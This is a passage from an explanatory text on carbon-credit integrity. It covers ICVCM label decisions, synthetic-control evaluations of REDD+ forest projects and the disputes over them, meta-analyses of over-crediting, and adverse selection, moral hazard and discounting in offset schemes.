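For benchmark analysis, the Council requires credit income to improve the project's finances "decisively" and raise its return to at least the benchmark (ICVCM, 2026). The hypothetical wind farm whose return rose from 9.1% to 9.8% would fail this condition because its return is still below the 10% benchmark, although it passed the CDM's comparison with that benchmark.

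The condition closes a gap, but it also gives developers a new reason to assume a high credit price. Some Chinese wind developers assumed high prices even when doing so could not help them pass. If the developer of the invented farm assumed a price about 25% higher, projected credit income would rise from $0.6 million to $0.75 million a year, enough to reach the benchmark.

The condition gives no figure for a "decisive" improvement, unlike Ecometrica's proposed two-point minimum, so certifiers must judge whether a gain of, say, 0.7 percentage points is enough.

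Despite the approval, the Council ruled out labels for any renewable energy credits issued in the past. The approval also covers only grid-connected plants, which excludes off-grid household systems. Verra (2026) said it would open grid-connected renewable energy to new projects in more countries.

The Council imposed the same financial condition on a methodology for capturing methane from coal mines. About 6.4 million credits already existed under the approved versions, but the Council expected few of them to qualify for the label. Many of the projects would probably meet the financial condition, because credits raise their returns far more than they raise the returns of wind farms. The requirement to use Verra's updated tool is a more likely obstacle, since the tool did not exist when the older projects registered. A credit without the label may therefore come from a project that needed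 the money but used an older test.

By April 2026, the Council had approved 40 methodologies and found that 25 others did not meet its requirements. An estimated 107 million credits could carry the label, about four times as many as in August 2024.

### Government use of the label

The Council's decisions could affect more of the market if governments adopt its principles as an official standard. In the UK government's *Raising integrity in the voluntary carbon and nature market*, ministers announced plans to consult on endorsing the Council's principles and assessment framework as minimum standards for credit quality. The consultation opened in April 2025 and received 200 responses. The UK government's *Voluntary carbon and nature markets* (2025) reports broad support for improving integrity, and calls for robust approaches to credit quality and for avoiding a patchwork of competing standards.

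The government had promised its response for the summer of 2026. BusinessGreen's *Government to publish guidance on 'responsible' voluntary carbon market participation* (2026) reported on 13 November that the response encouraged buyers to use independent ratings of carbon credits and promised clearer guidance from 2027. Ratings could help buyers tell better projects from weaker ones within a class, whether the class was approved or rejected.

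## Measuring the effect afterwards with comparison groups

Most of the tests so far concern what a developer knew, intended or expected to earn when it made its decision. An evaluator can instead wait several years and compare the project's site with similar places that had no project. The study of Indian wind farms used this kind of comparison, but only to test whether companies would have built the farms anyway. Researchers can also estimate how much forest a project saved, because satellites record deforestation even where nobody sells credits for preventing it.

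### How forest projects forecast their own baselines

REDD+ stands for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation, with the plus sign covering related work such as sustainable forest management. A REDD+ project earns credits by protecting forest that, according to its developer, people would otherwise have cleared. It might monitor the forest more closely or help local people farm without clearing more land. About two thirds of the land-use credits traded in 2021 came from REDD+, according to *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023).

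Under Verra's older methodologies, the developer chooses a reference area that seems to face similar threats and measures how quickly forest disappeared there, typically over ten years. The developer then uses that history to forecast losses in the project area. Some developers extend the past average, while others fit a trend or a more complex model. Verra issues credits for the gap between the forecast and the loss later recorded by satellite, minus a deduction for leakage. The forecast usually remains in use for ten years.

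Suppose a developer forecasts that its forest will lose 1,000 hectares in the project's first five years, and the forest loses 300. The project receives credits for saving 700 hectares, which the scheme converts into tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The forecast can be wrong even if the developer is honest. Brazil sharply reduced deforestation in the Amazon between 2004 and 2012, so developers who extended earlier trends predicted losses that government policy had already made unlikely. But developers also choose the reference area and often the methodology, and a higher forecast brings them more credits.

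### Building a synthetic control

A synthetic control is a weighted mix of untreated places that imitates a treated place before the treatment began. The evaluator first collects a pool of "donor" areas without a project. An algorithm then gives each donor a weight. No weight can be negative and the weights must add up to one, so the mix is always an average of real places. The algorithm looks for the weights that best reproduce the project area's earlier deforestation and other features, such as its slope and accessibility. If donor *j* has weight wⱼ and loses Yⱼ hectares after the project starts, while the project area loses Y₀, then:

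Estimated saving = Σ wⱼYⱼ − Y₀, where every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ wⱼ = 1

The table applies this to the invented project, using three donor areas of the same size. It matches only on past deforestation to keep the arithmetic short.

| Area | Hectares lost 6–10 years before the start | Hectares lost 1–5 years before the start | Hectares lost in the first 5 years after the start | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
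| Project | 200 | 260 | 300 | – |
| Donor A | 100 | 140 | 250 | 0.5 |
| Donor B | 300 | 380 | 550 | 0.5 |
| Donor C | 600 | 500 | 900 | 0 |
| Synthetic control | 200 | 260 | 400 | – |

An equal mix of A and B matches the project in both earlier periods, and adding any of C would make the match worse. After the project starts, the same mix loses 400 hectares and the project area loses 300. The project therefore saved about 100 hectares but received credits for 700.

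Unlike the developer's forecast, the synthetic control responds to events. If beef prices fall or the government starts enforcing its forest laws, deforestation drops in the donor areas too, so the project gets no credit for the decline.

Evaluators commonly check the result in two ways. They can fit the weights on the first part of the pre-project period and see whether the mix tracks the second part. They can also run a placebo test, which repeats the calculation for donor areas that never had a project. If those areas often show gaps of 150 hectares, a gap of 100 could easily be chance. The method also needs enough untreated places that resemble the treated one. These are hard to find for some forests and may be even harder to find for AI developers.

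### What the first evaluations found

*Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon* (West, Börner and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 Verra-certified projects with synthetic controls built from rural properties in Brazil's national land register. Only four projects had consistently less deforestation than their controls, and only one of those gaps, at Maísa, was larger than the placebo tests could account for. Even at Maísa, nearly 40% of the 50,000 credits may not have been additional.

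All 11 developers that based their forecasts on historical trends overstated deforestation. The Suruí project, in an Indigenous territory, was the exception, and its developers used a model built with local participation. Its result is less certain because the method could not reproduce earlier deforestation well for Suruí and one other project.

The 2023 study covered 27 projects in Peru, Colombia, Cambodia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania and Zambia. These countries had no comparable land register, so West and colleagues generated 1,000 random circles for each project, each as large as the project. They kept circles whose surroundings had lost forest at a similar rate. After dropping poor matches, they had 26 sites and found evidence of reduced deforestation at six. Half the Peruvian sites had significant reductions, but none of the African ones did.

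Eighteen of the projects had published enough data to calculate credits. Their developers had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that 5.5 million of these, or 6.2%, represented real reductions. These figures come from a January 2023 preprint of the study, which *Science* published that August. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) reported that about 94% of the credits did not represent real reductions.

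The 6.2% is probably too low, because West and colleagues counted the saving as zero for any project that failed the placebo test. If ten projects each saved 100 hectares but none of the gaps was statistically significant, the total would be counted as zero instead of 1,000 hectares. West and colleagues also estimated average effects for groups of projects, which avoids this problem. The Peruvian projects saved an estimated average of 686 hectares a year, compared with a loss of 3,661 forecast in their baselines. The estimate for the African projects was 412 hectares, compared with a forecast loss of 2,700, but it was not statistically significant.

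Guizar-Coutiño, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects*, used a different design and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They divided the forest into pixels about 30 metres across and sampled pixels from 40 projects in nine countries. They paired each with a pixel outside the project, in the same country and type of ecosystem, with a similar elevation, slope, and distance to towns and to recent clearing. In the first five years, deforestation was 47% lower in the projects than in the matched pixels, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 68%. It was lower at 34 of the 40 sites.

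But a project can reduce deforestation and still receive far too many credits. The invented project cut deforestation from 400 hectares to 300, yet six in seven of its credits represented no real reduction. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues estimated that the 40 projects together saved 66,754 hectares, about 0.8% of their area. Most of these forests were losing little to begin with, so there was little deforestation to prevent.

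The two teams disagreed about some projects. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues found that 11 of the 12 Brazilian projects had less deforestation than their matched pixels, compared with four in the 2020 study. They attribute the difference to how each team built its comparison group.

They also point out that conservation groups had often worked in these forests for years before the REDD+ project began, so some of the effect may come from that earlier work. A comparison group measures what a project achieved, not whether it would have gone ahead without credits, so the investment test and the other earlier tests are still needed.

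### The dispute over the comparison groups

Verra called the 2020 and 2023 studies "patently unreliable" and said they had ignored all socio-economic causes of deforestation. Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* adds that the sample was small compared with the 93 REDD+ projects in the registry. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) raise the most detailed objections in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Several of these researchers worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one belonged to a Verra advisory group. Those ties are a reason to check their objections carefully, but some of the objections are strong.

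The donor areas were a poor match for one Congolese project. The project protected dense rainforest, but three of its four donor areas were mostly savanna and the fourth was more than 600 kilometres away. The whole project area lay in a logging concession that the project aimed to keep inactive, while none of the donor areas contained a logging concession. Matching on past deforestation cannot account for a threat that has not yet begun, so the project may have saved much more forest than the synthetic control estimate.

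Mitchard and colleagues also repeated the checks on the period before the projects began. West and colleagues had accepted a synthetic control if its deforestation at the end of that period differed from the project's by no more than 0.5% of the project's total area, which is a loose standard for a forest that loses very little. Mitchard and colleagues applied two stricter tests, and 24 of 30 sites failed at least one. The results were also unstable. When Mitchard and colleagues removed the filter for deforestation in the surrounding area, seven sites switched between more and less deforestation than their controls. One Colombian project went from losing 7,000 hectares less than its control to losing 2,500 hectares more.

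This makes the 2023 verdicts on individual projects hard to rely on, but it does not show that the developers' forecasts were accurate. Mitchard and colleagues suggest matching pixels instead, and researchers who did so also found too many credits. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include West and Guizar-Coutiño, compared matched pixels with the reference areas that 17 developers had chosen. The matched pixels closely resembled the projects, while the reference areas were easier to reach and had less forest. At one Peruvian project, the average travel time was 25.5 hours from the project area but 13.8 hours from the adjacent reference area.

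A second objection concerns the satellite data. The 2023 study used a global map called Global Forest Change, whose creators warn against using it to calculate areas directly. Suppose a map detects a share *d* of real deforestation and wrongly marks a share *f* of intact forest as cleared. If these error rates are the same in the project and its control, then:

Measured saving = true saving × (*d* − *f*)

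For wet tropical forests, the map's creators report a detection rate of 0.83 and a false-alarm rate of 0.002, so a true saving of 100 hectares would appear as about 83. Mitchard and colleagues calculate that the same saving would appear as only 11 hectares with the rates from a study of drier African forests, where detection was 0.19 and false alarms were 0.08. Permian Global, a company that develops forest carbon projects, argues in its *Response to West et al. (2023)* that results from this map are not comparable with developers' locally calibrated measurements.

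Swinfield and colleagues tested whether global maps detect less deforestation than developers' own maps. In 36 project areas, a European Union map recorded a median loss of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% in the developers' reports. When they used a looser definition of forest, the difference was no longer significant. This is good evidence for the studies that used the European map, including those of Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues. It doesn't show whether the other map, used in the 2023 study, misses deforestation, which could be a serious problem for that study's projects in drier parts of Africa.

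Mitchard and colleagues also found errors in the calculation of credits. For instance, West and colleagues had compared the real savings with the number of credits developers forecast, not the smaller number Verra issued. Correcting these errors would raise the share of credits backed by real savings from 6.1% to 9.8%.

### Could local threats explain the gap?

The hardest objection to answer is that comparison groups don't account for local conditions, such as who owns the land or whether loggers are about to arrive. If developers choose forests because they face such threats, the matched forests are less threatened than the project forests, and the projects saved more forest than researchers estimate.

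In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the over-crediting. They first repeated the 2022 evaluation with larger plots and several statistical methods. For the 23 projects with comparable data, developers had claimed about 123,000 hectares of avoided deforestation, 3.9 times the estimated 32,000. Two projects accounted for nearly half of the claimed area.

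Accessibility, measured by travel time to the nearest town or city, was the known factor most strongly linked to both deforestation and the location of projects. The researchers recalculated each project's saving as if a hidden factor were as influential as accessibility, then two and three times as influential.

| Assumed hidden factor | Projects whose claims the estimate could support, out of 23 |
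|---|---:|
| None | 5 |
| As strong as accessibility | 10 |
| Twice as strong | 15 |
| Three times as strong | 17 |

The "cannot" in the paper's title is too strong. A hidden factor twice as influential as accessibility would account for the discrepancies in most of the 23 projects. But nobody has identified a factor that powerful, and it would have to skew the comparisons in the same direction in project after project. Even a factor three times as influential as accessibility would leave six projects claiming too much, including those with the largest discrepancies.

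### Where the excess credits came from

Swinfield and colleagues combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. On average, 36 of the projects had reduced deforestation, though the reduction was statistically significant at only 12. Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 26.5. Excluding the nine projects that issued the most credits lowered the ratio to about 4. Two projects in Madagascar and one in Peru had claimed less avoided deforestation than they achieved.

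The six evaluations agree, but they are not fully independent. West led two of them, Guizar-Coutiño led another two, and Swinfield's team produced a fifth. Several also use the same forest map. Permian Global complained that nobody had shown synthetic controls to be more accurate than developers' methods. Researchers have partly answered this by testing these approaches on simulated landscapes where the true deforestation rate is known.

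Swinfield and colleagues could also separate the causes of over-crediting for 17 projects. These projects claimed to have prevented deforestation of a median 0.95% of their forest a year, while matched pixels suggested 0.18%. They attributed about 57% of the excess to the choice of reference area and 78% to the models that developers used to forecast deforestation. These shares add up to more than 100% because developers' maps recorded less deforestation, which partly offset the other two errors. The exact split is very uncertain with only 17 projects, but both main causes were developers' choices.

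Verra has since taken some of those choices away with a new methodology, VM0048, published on 27 November 2023. Third World Network, an advocacy group, notes that Verra itself now manages how baselines are set. Independent data providers calculate them, starting from average deforestation across a whole jurisdiction, such as a country or province, over the previous five or six years. If this method gave the invented project a baseline of 500 hectares, the project would earn credits for 200 hectares instead of 700.

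That would still be twice the estimated saving. Swinfield and colleagues consider the new rules a substantial improvement but object that the forecasts are still based on past deforestation. In jurisdictions without projects, actual deforestation has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. A government that expects deforestation to fall would also have more reason to join. Individual projects within a jurisdiction can still take their baselines from spatial models of future deforestation, which have caused errors before.

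Swinfield and colleagues would prefer to issue credits only after comparing each project with matched forests. This would not delay payment, since developers already have to wait for satellite measurements of their own forest. But it would make income harder to predict and so weaken the incentive to protect a forest. In their 2023 study, West and colleagues also mention the risk that someone could deliberately damage the comparison forests to make a project look better.

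### Combining the evidence across project types

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combines 14 studies covering 2,346 credited projects. It estimates that less than 16% of the credits from the types of project it assessed represent real emission reductions. The paper also reviews 51 studies of similar activities that earned no credits, such as handing out efficient stoves, but uses these only to interpret the results.

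| Project type | Share of credits that were real | Main comparison |
|---|---:|---|
| Wind power in China | 0% | Wind farms built without credits |
| Improved forest management in the United States | 0% | Similar forests outside the scheme |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Published research, and households without the new stove |
| Destruction of sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆) | 16% | The same plants when extra waste gas earned no credits, and standard emission values |
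| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Similar forests without a project |
| Destruction of HFC-23 | 68% | The same plants when extra waste gas earned no credits |

Probst and colleagues recorded a zero where a study found no statistically significant effect. As with the forest projects, the zeros may hide small real savings.

Like the 85% figure for the CDM, the overall figure combines additionality with measurement, so it does not mean that 84% of the reductions would have happened anyway. Probst and colleagues calculate the real share as:

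Real share = A × I / C

C is the number of credits, I is the reduction in tonnes after the evaluator has corrected the measurements, and A is the share of that reduction that was additional, between 0 and 1. A project with 100 credits scores 20% if it cut emissions by 100 tonnes but only a fifth of that was additional, or if it cut only 20 tonnes but all of that was additional. The underlying studies often estimated only I or only A.

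The wind study tested only additionality. It found no significant evidence that Chinese wind farms with credits were less profitable than those without. Projects that destroy HFC-23 or SF₆ are very likely to be additional, as landfill flares are, but some had inflated baselines because the plants produced more waste gas when they could earn credits for destroying it.

The cookstove figure also concerns measurement. It comes mainly from research by Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, who recalculated the savings from 51 projects and found that they had achieved 10.9% of what they claimed. The projects had therefore received about nine times as many credits as they should have. Developers had overestimated how often people used the new stoves and how much of the saved firewood would have come from forests that would not grow back. Many relied on surveys, in which people may give the answer they think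 the developer wants. The most reliable methodology used meters to measure stove or fuel use.

A small randomised trial in India supports these doubts. Researchers gave new stoves to 96 of 187 households, chosen at random, and found no significant difference in firewood use between the two groups. Forty percent of the households with a new stove also kept using their old one. Neither study examined whether families would have bought efficient stoves without the project, so the real share could be lower than 11%.

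The figure for avoided deforestation averages results that differ widely. The two studies led by West imply that 8% of credits were real, while the 2022 evaluation implies 42%. Some of that difference comes from the choice of projects. For the 26 projects both teams assessed, the estimates were 10.5% and 18.5%. But their scores for individual projects had a correlation of only 0.4, so the teams agree that developers received too many credits but agree much less on which projects deserved them.

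Probst and colleagues cover 972 million credits, 19% of all those issued, and estimate that 812 million did not represent real emissions reductions. Those totals imply that about 16.5% of the credits were real, slightly above the reported "less than 16%". They did not evaluate every project. For forests and cookstoves, they applied the average from the studied projects to all credits issued under the same methodologies.

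The 16% also cannot be applied to the rest of the market. Probst and colleagues found no suitable studies of landfill gas, for example, where projects are likely to be additional. They call 812 million empty credits a lower bound because other research has found problems in project types they did not cover. That is reasonable for the total number in the whole market, but the 16% could rise or fall as researchers evaluate the other four fifths of the market.

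## What applicants know and assessors do not

Most evaluations find that far too many carbon credits are issued. If additionality tests and baselines erred at random, the credits wrongly issued to some projects might roughly balance those wrongly denied to others. One reason they don't is that developers choose whether to apply, and they know more about their own costs and plans than any assessor does. Those who would have acted anyway tend to be the most eager to apply, which economists call adverse selection.

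### Who gains most from applying

Suppose a credit sells for $5 a tonne, and three developers could each cut emissions by the same amount. After all other income, one project costs its developer nothing, another costs $3 for each tonne saved, and the third costs $8. The free project will go ahead with or without credits, and its developer gains $5 a tonne by applying. The $8 project would lose $3 a tonne even with credits, so its developer doesn't apply. The developer of the $3 project gains $2 a tonne by applying, and this project is the only additional one because it wouldn't go ahead without credits.

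The project that needs credits least therefore profits most from them. If consultants' and certifiers' fees come to $2.50 a credit, the developer of the free project still makes $2.50, but the developer of the $3 project would lose 50 cents, and so drops out. A fall in the credit price to $2.50 would have the same effect. Making applications more expensive can drive away the additional project and keep the one that would have gone ahead anyway.

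An assessor who knew the three costs could approve the $3 project and reject the free one. But developers supply the cost figures and can choose favourable ones, as the investment test showed.

### How far testing can help

Suppose 100 developers each submit one project, and 20 of the projects are additional. A test passes 80% of the additional projects and 30% of the others, so it approves 16 additional projects and 24 that would have gone ahead anyway. Only 40% of the approved projects are additional, even though the test classifies 72 of the 100 correctly.

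In general, if *s* is the share of applicants that are additional, *a* is the share of those that pass, and *b* is the share of the others that pass, then:

Additional share of approved projects = *sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*)

The test wrongly rejects a share 1 − *a* of additional projects, here 20%, and wrongly approves a share *b* of non-additional ones, here 30%. Raising the standard of proof usually increases wrongful rejections and reduces wrongful approvals. The table uses invented pass rates for the same 100 applicants.

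| Test | Pass rates (additional / other) | Additional approved | Others approved | Additional share | Additional rejected |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% / 100% | 20 | 80 | 20% | 0 |
| Original | 80% / 30% | 16 | 24 | 40% | 4 |
| Stricter | 60% / 10% | 12 | 8 | 60% | 8 |
| Strictest | 40% / 5% | 8 | 4 | 67% | 12 |
| Original strictness, better evidence | 80% / 10% | 16 | 8 | 67% | 4 |

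The stricter test rejects 16 more non-additional projects than the original test, but also four more additional ones. The strictest test rejects only another four non-additional projects, along with another four additional ones. With better evidence, assessors approve twice as many additional projects as under the strictest test, and the same share of approved projects are additional. But the developer usually holds that evidence.

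The mix of applicants matters as much as the test. If 80 of the 100 projects were additional, the original test would approve 64 of them and six others, so 91% of the approved projects would be additional. The same assessor could therefore do well with landfill flares and badly with wind farms. An assessor that cannot improve the test or the mix can still limit credits to part of each claimed cut.

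### When the scheme misjudges emissions

Adverse selection also affects how many credits each participant earns. Bushnell's *The Economics of Carbon Offsets* (2012) considers a regulator that knows an industry's average emissions but not what each firm would emit. Suppose ten factories each have a baseline of 100 tonnes. Without credits, five would emit 80 tonnes and five would emit 120, so the baseline is right on average. The cleaner five join and earn 20 credits each without changing anything. The dirtier five would have to cut 20 tonnes before earning any credits, so they stay out. The buyers of the credits can then emit 100 more tonnes, though no factory has cut its emissions.

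The result looks different if the regulator has overestimated the whole industry's emissions. Suppose all ten factories would emit 80 tonnes each. They earn 200 empty credits, and buyers emit 200 tonnes more. But the factories emit 800 tonnes instead of the expected 1,000, so the total is no higher than the regulator planned for. Bushnell calls this a "pleasant surprise" and argues that offsets can still be useful because they let the capped industries adjust to the lower emissions. That is a fair defence if the cap was right in the first place, although emissions are still 200 tonnes higher than they would have been without the offset scheme.

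One proposed remedy is to credit whole sectors of a country's economy instead of individual projects. A country would earn credits if, for example, its transport emissions fell below an agreed baseline, and would face no penalty if they didn't. But countries would still choose whether to join, and *Adverse Selection in an Opt-in Emissions Trading Program*, which uses transport as its case study, warns that the regulator's forecasts are very uncertain.

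*The Trouble With Voluntary Emissions Trading* (Millard-Ball, 2013) shows that a more generous baseline can either raise or lower the additional share of credits, so lowering every baseline as a precaution could reduce that share. An invented example with two countries illustrates why. Without credits, Country A would emit 90 million tonnes and Country B 110 million. A can cut 10 million tonnes and B can cut 15 million, each at $3 a tonne, and credits sell for $5.

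| Baseline for each country (million tonnes) | Credits to A (millions) | Credits to B (millions) | Empty credits (millions) | Empty share |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| 105 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 43% |
| 115 | 35 | 20 | 30 | 55% |

With a baseline of 100, B would spend $45 million on cuts and earn only $25 million from credits, so it stays out. A baseline of 105 gives A more empty credits but also makes it worthwhile for B to join and cut its emissions. At 115, both countries receive credits for doing nothing, and the empty share rises again. A regulator that doesn't know what the countries would emit cannot tell which of these baselines is best.

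### Power stations that volunteered for a cap

The American acid rain programme was an early test of these ideas. From 1995 it capped sulphur dioxide from 263 large, dirty generating units and let their owners trade permits, each of which allowed one ton of emissions. Owners could also volunteer other units that the law would not cover until 2000. For each volunteered unit, the owner received permits for roughly what the unit had emitted in the late 1980s, and could sell any unused permits or apply them to dirtier units.

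*Voluntary Compliance with Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Montero 1998) identified 620 eligible units, of which 182 had joined. Emissions at those 182 had already fallen from 1.38 million tons in 1985 to 0.97 million in 1993, while emissions at the units that stayed out had risen from 2.10 million to 2.51 million. The decline happened mainly because railways had begun to carry low-sulphur coal from Wyoming much more cheaply. The permit formula was based on past data and so did not account for this change, even though the regulator had tightened it after environmental groups complained about unneeded permits.

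In 1995 the volunteers received 1.33 million permits and emitted 0.85 million tons. Montero estimated that they would have emitted 1.08 million tons if they had not joined. About 226,000 of their surplus permits therefore reflected real cuts, and about 250,000 did not. The 95% confidence interval for the real cuts is 74,000 to 378,000 tons.

Volunteering also attracted some units that could cut emissions cheaply. In Montero's statistical model of 316 coal-fired units, an average unit had a 32% chance of joining. A permit surplus one standard deviation above average raised this to 84%. An emission rate one standard deviation above average, which Montero used as a sign that further cuts would be cheap, raised it to 70%. The case for letting polluters choose is that owners who can cut cheaply have a reason to join. Montero's *Optimal design of a phase-in emissions trading program with voluntary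 compliance options* describes the regulator's problem as a trade-off between these cheap cuts and the excess permits that come with them.

Montero estimated that cheaper cuts saved $16.7 million and that excess permits saved their owners $32.3 million in clean-up costs. The extra pollution did about $51 million of damage, assuming that each ton did $300 of damage and that the permits were used in 2000. The net loss was about $2 million, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of $25 million to a gain of $21 million. Using the US Environmental Protection Agency's much higher estimate of the damage would raise the loss to several hundred million dollars. The evidence that units with surplus permits joined more often is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the voluntary option did harm overall.

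Evidence of adverse selection in other voluntary programmes is mixed. Montero cites two studies that found strong adverse selection in energy conservation schemes, and one by Arora and Cason that found none in the Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme.

### Factories in China and India

Chen, Ryan and Xu's *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets* (2025) compares Chinese manufacturers that sold CDM credits with similar firms outside the scheme, using project records and government data on each firm's fuel use and output. The credits were mostly for using waste heat and gas, saving energy or switching fuel. According to their summary, *Paying to Pollute* (2025), participants had forecast that emissions would fall by 20%, but emissions rose by 49% over four years. At firms whose applications failed, they rose by 25%.

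Chen and colleagues estimate that 35 percentage points of the 49% came from selection. Fast-growing firms were more likely to apply and to win approval, and they would have emitted more anyway. The remaining 14 points came from the projects, which made production cheaper and so helped the firms expand. On these figures, the approved firms would have outgrown the rejected ones even without their projects, so the screening seems to have favoured fast-growing firms.

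The split depends on a model of how firms invest, part of which is puzzling. Chen and colleagues say that firms became more efficient and expanded as a result, yet emissions per unit of output stayed flat. Both could be true if cheaper energy led firms to use more of it, but flat emissions per unit are not direct evidence of greater efficiency.

They also estimate that trading brought Chinese firms $7 a ton and European buyers $14, while the extra emissions did $89 a ton of damage. The total loss comes to about $65 billion. A lower estimate of climate damage would shrink this loss, but the damage would have to be below $21 a ton, the combined private gain, for the trades to produce a net benefit.

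Liu and Martin (2016) identified the Indian manufacturers behind more than 600 CDM projects of similar types. Allowing for size and industry, they found no evidence that applicants' emissions were more likely to be falling before they applied. In this respect, the applicants differ from the American power stations, which had started to clean up years earlier. But the finding cannot rule out free riders, because a firm that had already decided to replace its boiler the following year would also show no earlier decline.

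### Forest owners who were not going to cut

A landowner who never intended to fell any trees gives up nothing by promising to leave them standing. California's forest offset scheme often set the baseline at the average carbon per hectare for the same type of forest in the region. Probst and colleagues report that Stapp and colleagues studied 90 projects and found that owners of enrolled land had been logging less than average for decades. Their forests already held more carbon than the baseline, so they could earn credits without changing how they managed the land.

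Across all 90 projects, Stapp and colleagues found no significant change in the first five years. But timber investment managers and property trusts logged less after joining, while other owners logged more. A scheme that admitted only those managers and trusts might do better, but this would need checking on new projects because some groups will look better than others by chance.

Payments for conservation outside carbon markets face the same difficulty. Probst and colleagues note that one documented reason such schemes disappoint is that people who never intended to clear their land sign up. Other reasons are that administrators protect forests under little threat and that schemes fail to punish people who break the rules. *Bigger is Better*, which models payments for avoided deforestation, points to subsidies that bring in every landowner. This removes self-selection, but the government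 must pay a great deal to people who would have kept their trees anyway.

### Who pays the certifier

Certifiers are supposed to supply information the scheme lacks, but the developer chooses and pays them. A certifier that rejects a project risks losing future work from that developer and perhaps from others who hear about it. If it approves a non-additional project, the harm falls mainly on people who are not its clients. The certifier could lose its accreditation for such an approval, but only if somebody discovers the mistake.

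Even a modest bias could matter. If the original test passed 60% of non-additional projects instead of 30%, it would approve 48 of them along with the 16 additional ones, and the share of approved projects that are additional would fall from 40% to 25%.

The CDM's record is consistent with a conflict of interest among certifiers, whom developers choose and pay. Certifiers approved projects without the required evidence of prior consideration, and some copied developers' claims about comparable plants word for word. But haste, low fees or ignorance could also explain these failures. The scheme could remove much of the conflict by collecting a standard fee from developers and assigning certifiers itself, though even an independent certifier would know less about a project than its developer.

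### Making more waste in order to destroy it

Besides taking advantage of what they know, applicants can change their behaviour to raise the baseline, which economists call moral hazard. The clearest cases come from factories that make industrial gases.

According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, refrigerant factories could destroy their waste HFC-23 for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked above €24 in 2008. Nineteen projects earned over 540 million credits, about a third of the CDM's total supply at the time. Bushnell says the credits were arguably worth far more than the refrigerant.

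Like landfill flares, projects that destroy HFC-23 would pass almost any test of additionality, but a factory could earn more by producing more of the waste gas. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for it. Two of the plants provide unusually direct evidence because each can be compared with itself over time.

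Russian factories went further under Joint Implementation, another Kyoto Protocol crediting scheme. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* describes research by Schneider and Anja Kollmuss on a plant in Perm that makes sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), a gas used in electrical equipment. The plant's waste SF₆ amounted to 2% of its useful output before it could earn credits, and 16.9% between 2008 and 2010.

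The plant's waste therefore rose from 20 tonnes to 169 for every 1,000 tonnes of useful gas. At the old rate, only about 12% of that waste would have existed. Making and destroying the other 149 tonnes does little direct harm to the climate, but it creates credits that let buyers emit more. Schneider estimates that Russian plants received between 28 million and 33 million extra credits for HFC-23 and SF₆ together. Host governments decided whether to ask for international supervision, and only 3% of all Joint Implementation credits came from projects that had it.

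Limiting credits at Perm to the old waste rate of 2% would have removed most of the reward. But a factory can also raise its total output during the years that set its baseline. Carbon Pulse reports that a study by the research institute Resources for the Future found that some HFC-23 plants had increased production in their baseline years, 2001 to 2004, and later received too many credits. Other plants received too few, and the study concluded that the two errors may have cancelled out.

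That would be reassuring about the total number of credits, but not about the incentive. The CDM Executive Board eventually revised its HFC-23 methodology to stop plants from profiting from extra waste. Probst and colleagues report that most plants never used the new version, because demand for credits had collapsed and the plants had stopped issuing them.

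## Crediting less than is claimed

If an assessor cannot tell which applicants would have acted anyway, the scheme can accept them all and issue fewer credits than they claim. This is called discounting, and it is unrelated to the discount rate in the investment test. Someone judging AI pledges could likewise count only part of what developers claim.

Suppose 100 projects each claim to save 10,000 tonnes a year, and 50 of them would have gone ahead without credits. Together they claim 1 million tonnes, but only 500,000 of those are additional. If the scheme issues one credit for every two claimed tonnes, it issues 500,000 credits. Buyers can then emit 500,000 tonnes more, and the additional savings offset those emissions.

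Credits match actual emission reductions only across the group as a whole. Each credit from a non-additional project still represents no additional reduction, and each additional project gets credit for half of what it achieved. These two errors cancel out in a capped market.

Proposals to discount CDM credits date from the late 2000s, when governments were negotiating what would follow the Kyoto Protocol's first round of targets. A climate bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2009, but that never became law, would have required companies, from 2018, to hand over 1.25 international offset credits for each ton they emitted. This is a 20% discount, enough to compensate if one credit in five represents no real emissions cut.

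Someone has to choose how much to discount credits, and the evidence rarely supports only one rate. Calel and colleagues estimated that 54% of registered Indian wind farms were worth building without credits, but their estimate fell to 10% when they matched farms closely by size. A regulator could therefore use the same study to defend very different discounts.

### Who leaves when credits shrink

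The main objection to a uniform discount is that it worsens adverse selection. Like a fall in the credit price, it can drive out developers with real costs while free riders still gain by applying.

In the example above, suppose a credit sells for $5 and the 50 non-additional projects cost their developers nothing extra. Of the additional projects, 25 cost $2 per tonne saved and 25 cost $4.

| Credits per claimed tonne | Income per claimed tonne | Non-additional projects | Additional projects | Credits issued | Tonnes really saved | Excess credits |
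|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $5.00 | 50 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 1/2 | $2.50 | 50 | 25 | 375,000 | 250,000 | 125,000 |
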